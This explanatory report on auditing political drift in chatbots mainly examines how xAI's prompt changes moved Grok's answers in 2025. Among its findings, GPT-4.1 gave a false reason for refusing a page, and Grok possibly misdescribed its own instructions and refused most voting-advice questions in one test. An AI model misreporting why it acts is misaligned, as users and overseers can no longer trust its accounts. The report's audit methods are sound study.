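The auditor takes the five questions with the largest changes and five more at random, and reads March and June answers to each without seeing the dates. She looks for anything the scores can't show, such as a new law that many June answers mention. On the abortion pages, Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5's refusals referred to "detailed medical instructions or dosages", which suggests a rule about medical safety rather than abortion politics. But they also found that some stated reasons were unreliable. GPT-4.1 said it refused a page on the persecution of Uyghurs because of its length, although it repeated more than 380 longer pages.

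**Facts and news.** On 3 September 2025, in the same week as the first abortion refusals, Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who distribute abortion medication. Dai and colleagues say they can only speculate about a connection. News reaches a model through web search, retraining, or someone at the company who reads it and changes a rule.

Repeating the questions with search off tests the first of these routes. Asking other companies' chatbots the same questions helps test the rest. If all their answers shifted in the same month, the auditor should suspect a common cause such as a new law. GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel rose while GPT-5's didn't, so the news alone can't explain the rise.

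### Grok in the summer of 2025

The New York Times article "How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image" examined the changes to Grok, drawing on thousands of answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They used the API, each time with a system prompt that xAI had used at an earlier date. This let them recreate old versions that nobody had tested at the time.

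One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. In June, a user on X complained that Grok had called right-wing violence deadlier. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix.

In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported for Fortune that in early July xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them, and to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Under the 6 July prompt, Grok answered that the left had been linked to more violent incidents. The same week it praised Hitler in public, and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the prompt. In the 11 July prompt, xAI told Grok to be more independent and not to trust the mainstream media blindly. On 15 July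 xAI restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. This is the Times's wording as quoted by FlowingData, and heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* gives the same account. But The Decoder reports that the social answers "still leaned left". An answer can lean left without having moved, so only the Times's version describes drift.

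These accounts don't give exact counts, so the table uses invented ones that fit the description. The p-values come from the sign test.

| Questions | Moved right | Moved left | Unchanged | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 41 | 22 | 14 | 5 | 0.24 |
| Government and economy | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0.0001 |
| Social issues | 2 | 12 | 3 | 0.01 |

An auditor who tested only the total would have found no clear shift to the right, although the answers had changed a great deal. The movement within each topic is clear, even with the threshold halved to 0.025 because there are two tests. This assumes she sorted the questions into topics beforehand.

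The total hides the pattern because "right-wing" is too broad a target for one question family. Kaufman, Rahwan and Zaki (2025) found a similar pattern in 31 models measured at one time, whose small overall partisan leanings were the net result of extreme views on separate topics that offset one another. Subtracting controls would also have misled the auditor here if social issues had been the control for economics. With a shift of 0.10 to the right on one and 0.06 to the left on the other, the subtraction would give a "specific" shift of 0.16, larger than any that occurred.

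The advantage of recreating versions over comparing stored answers is that if only the prompt differs between two tests, the prompt must have caused any difference beyond noise. The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. But a recreation shows how an old prompt affects the model behind the API, which may not be what users saw in July. xAI may also have been changing the model. In June, as PolitiFact reported, Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on, and many of the replies were false.

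No one seems to have published a repeat of the 41 questions, and tests of Grok from 2026 gave conflicting results. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post investigation in which Grok still leaned left more often than not. In Convovo's October test of voting advice, Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92% of the time when it named a candidate from one of the two main parties, according to 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a report for Taiwan's Yam News. Arguing about issues and recommending candidates are different tasks, and Convovo left web search on. Neither result shows whether the July 2025 shift lasted.

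### What outsiders can infer about cause

The table sets out the main causes an auditor can test from outside, and the records that would settle each one.

| Possible cause | Test from outside | Developer's records |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Replay the questions with the old and new prompts | Unpublished prompts and the reasons for each edit |
| Training | Run both versions through the API without a prompt, while both are available | Training data and test results for each checkpoint |
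| Web search | Repeat with search off and compare the sources | Rules for choosing and ranking sources |
| Safety filter | Compare error codes and refusals | The policy and the date it changed |
| Trial on some users | Ask from several accounts on the same day | Which accounts received which version |

Bhatia and colleagues showed that training can move a stance a long way, but training is the hardest cause to establish from outside. An auditor can show that the new version still differs when its prompt is removed, but has to guess which training data caused the difference.

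A test can easily change two things at once, as Convovo's follow-up did. With search off and the candidates' names and parties listed, Grok refused all three times in 441 of 479 races. Its earlier picks may have depended on search, but adding the names may also have affected the result. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) mentions a smaller test without web access in which Grok refused 27 times out of 30, so search probably matters. Begeek also reports that the researchers noticed extra, hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests, so an outsider who replays a published prompt can't be sure that it is the whole prompt.

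Search can cause drift even when the company has changed nothing. In July 2025 the news agency AFP reported, in a story carried by SpaceDaily, that Grok looked up Musk's posts on X before answering some political questions. If Musk began posting different views, those answers could change too.

### Intent

A shift in the scores doesn't show why anyone made the change. For Grok, other sources provide evidence of intent that is about as close to proof as an outsider can get. WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that when the chatbot named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk publicly said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates.

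The Decoder concludes that the political slant of the public Grok came from deliberate editorial choices. That's convincing for the wording of the prompts, which somebody at xAI had to write, but less so for all of their effects, since nobody has suggested that Musk wanted Grok to move left on abortion. Quiroz-Gutierrez considered it unclear whether Musk was driving the changes at all. In May, a single employee had added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to the prompt without authorisation, an edit that would have looked like company policy to anyone who saw only Grok's answers.

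Asking the chatbot does not help explain an alarm. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that Grok told a reporter xAI had acted to make it "politically neutral". Grok also denied having instructions to consult Musk's opinions, which may have been true, since a model can pick up such a habit without an instruction. The reporter could not tell whether either answer reflected knowledge of xAI's decisions or was only a plausible story assembled from the news.

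The developer's own tests before the release would be the most revealing record, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether the company knew about a shift. A company that measured a 12-point shift on immigration and released the model anyway at least accepted it. If the company never measured stances, the shift may have been an accident.

### When a shift is a correction

Some drift is an improvement. If the March chatbot based its arguments on an outdated figure for refugee arrivals, its answers should change once it has the correct figure. A developer who defends a shift as a correction should be able to name the error and the evidence against the old answer.

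Grok's changes mostly fail this test. On 8 July its answer was that there were potentially infinitely many genders, and by 11 July its answer was that science recognised only two. No discovery in those three days could have justified the switch, whichever answer one prefers. The question about political violence is less simple, because a good answer would address both which side commits more attacks and which side's attacks kill more people. The auditor would have to check the new claim against the research instead of treating any move to the right as an error.

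A change is easier to defend when the company discloses it. OpenAI announced that GPT-5 would refuse less often, and AI Watchman found a refusal rate of 1.2% for GPT-5, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1. To its credit, xAI also published its prompts, which made the Times's experiment possible. But a reader of the July prompts could hardly have predicted how they would affect answers about discrimination. Users would learn far more if companies published the measured effects along with the instructions.

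Many questions about immigration have no correct answer, so a company can appeal only to a rule about how its chatbot should behave when answering them. Penn Mediated points out that Anthropic aims for even-handedness and OpenAI for objectivity, that Google's Gemini has tended to avoid questions about politicians and elections, and that some researchers think neutrality is the wrong goal. An auditor can check whether a shift fits the company's stated rule without choosing between these approaches. If support had fallen from 70% to 20% because most answers now set out both sides, a company that promises balance could call the change a correction. A rise in support from 50% to 60%, with fewer opposing answers and no increase in balanced ones, doesn't fit that promise, and the company would have to explain it some other way.
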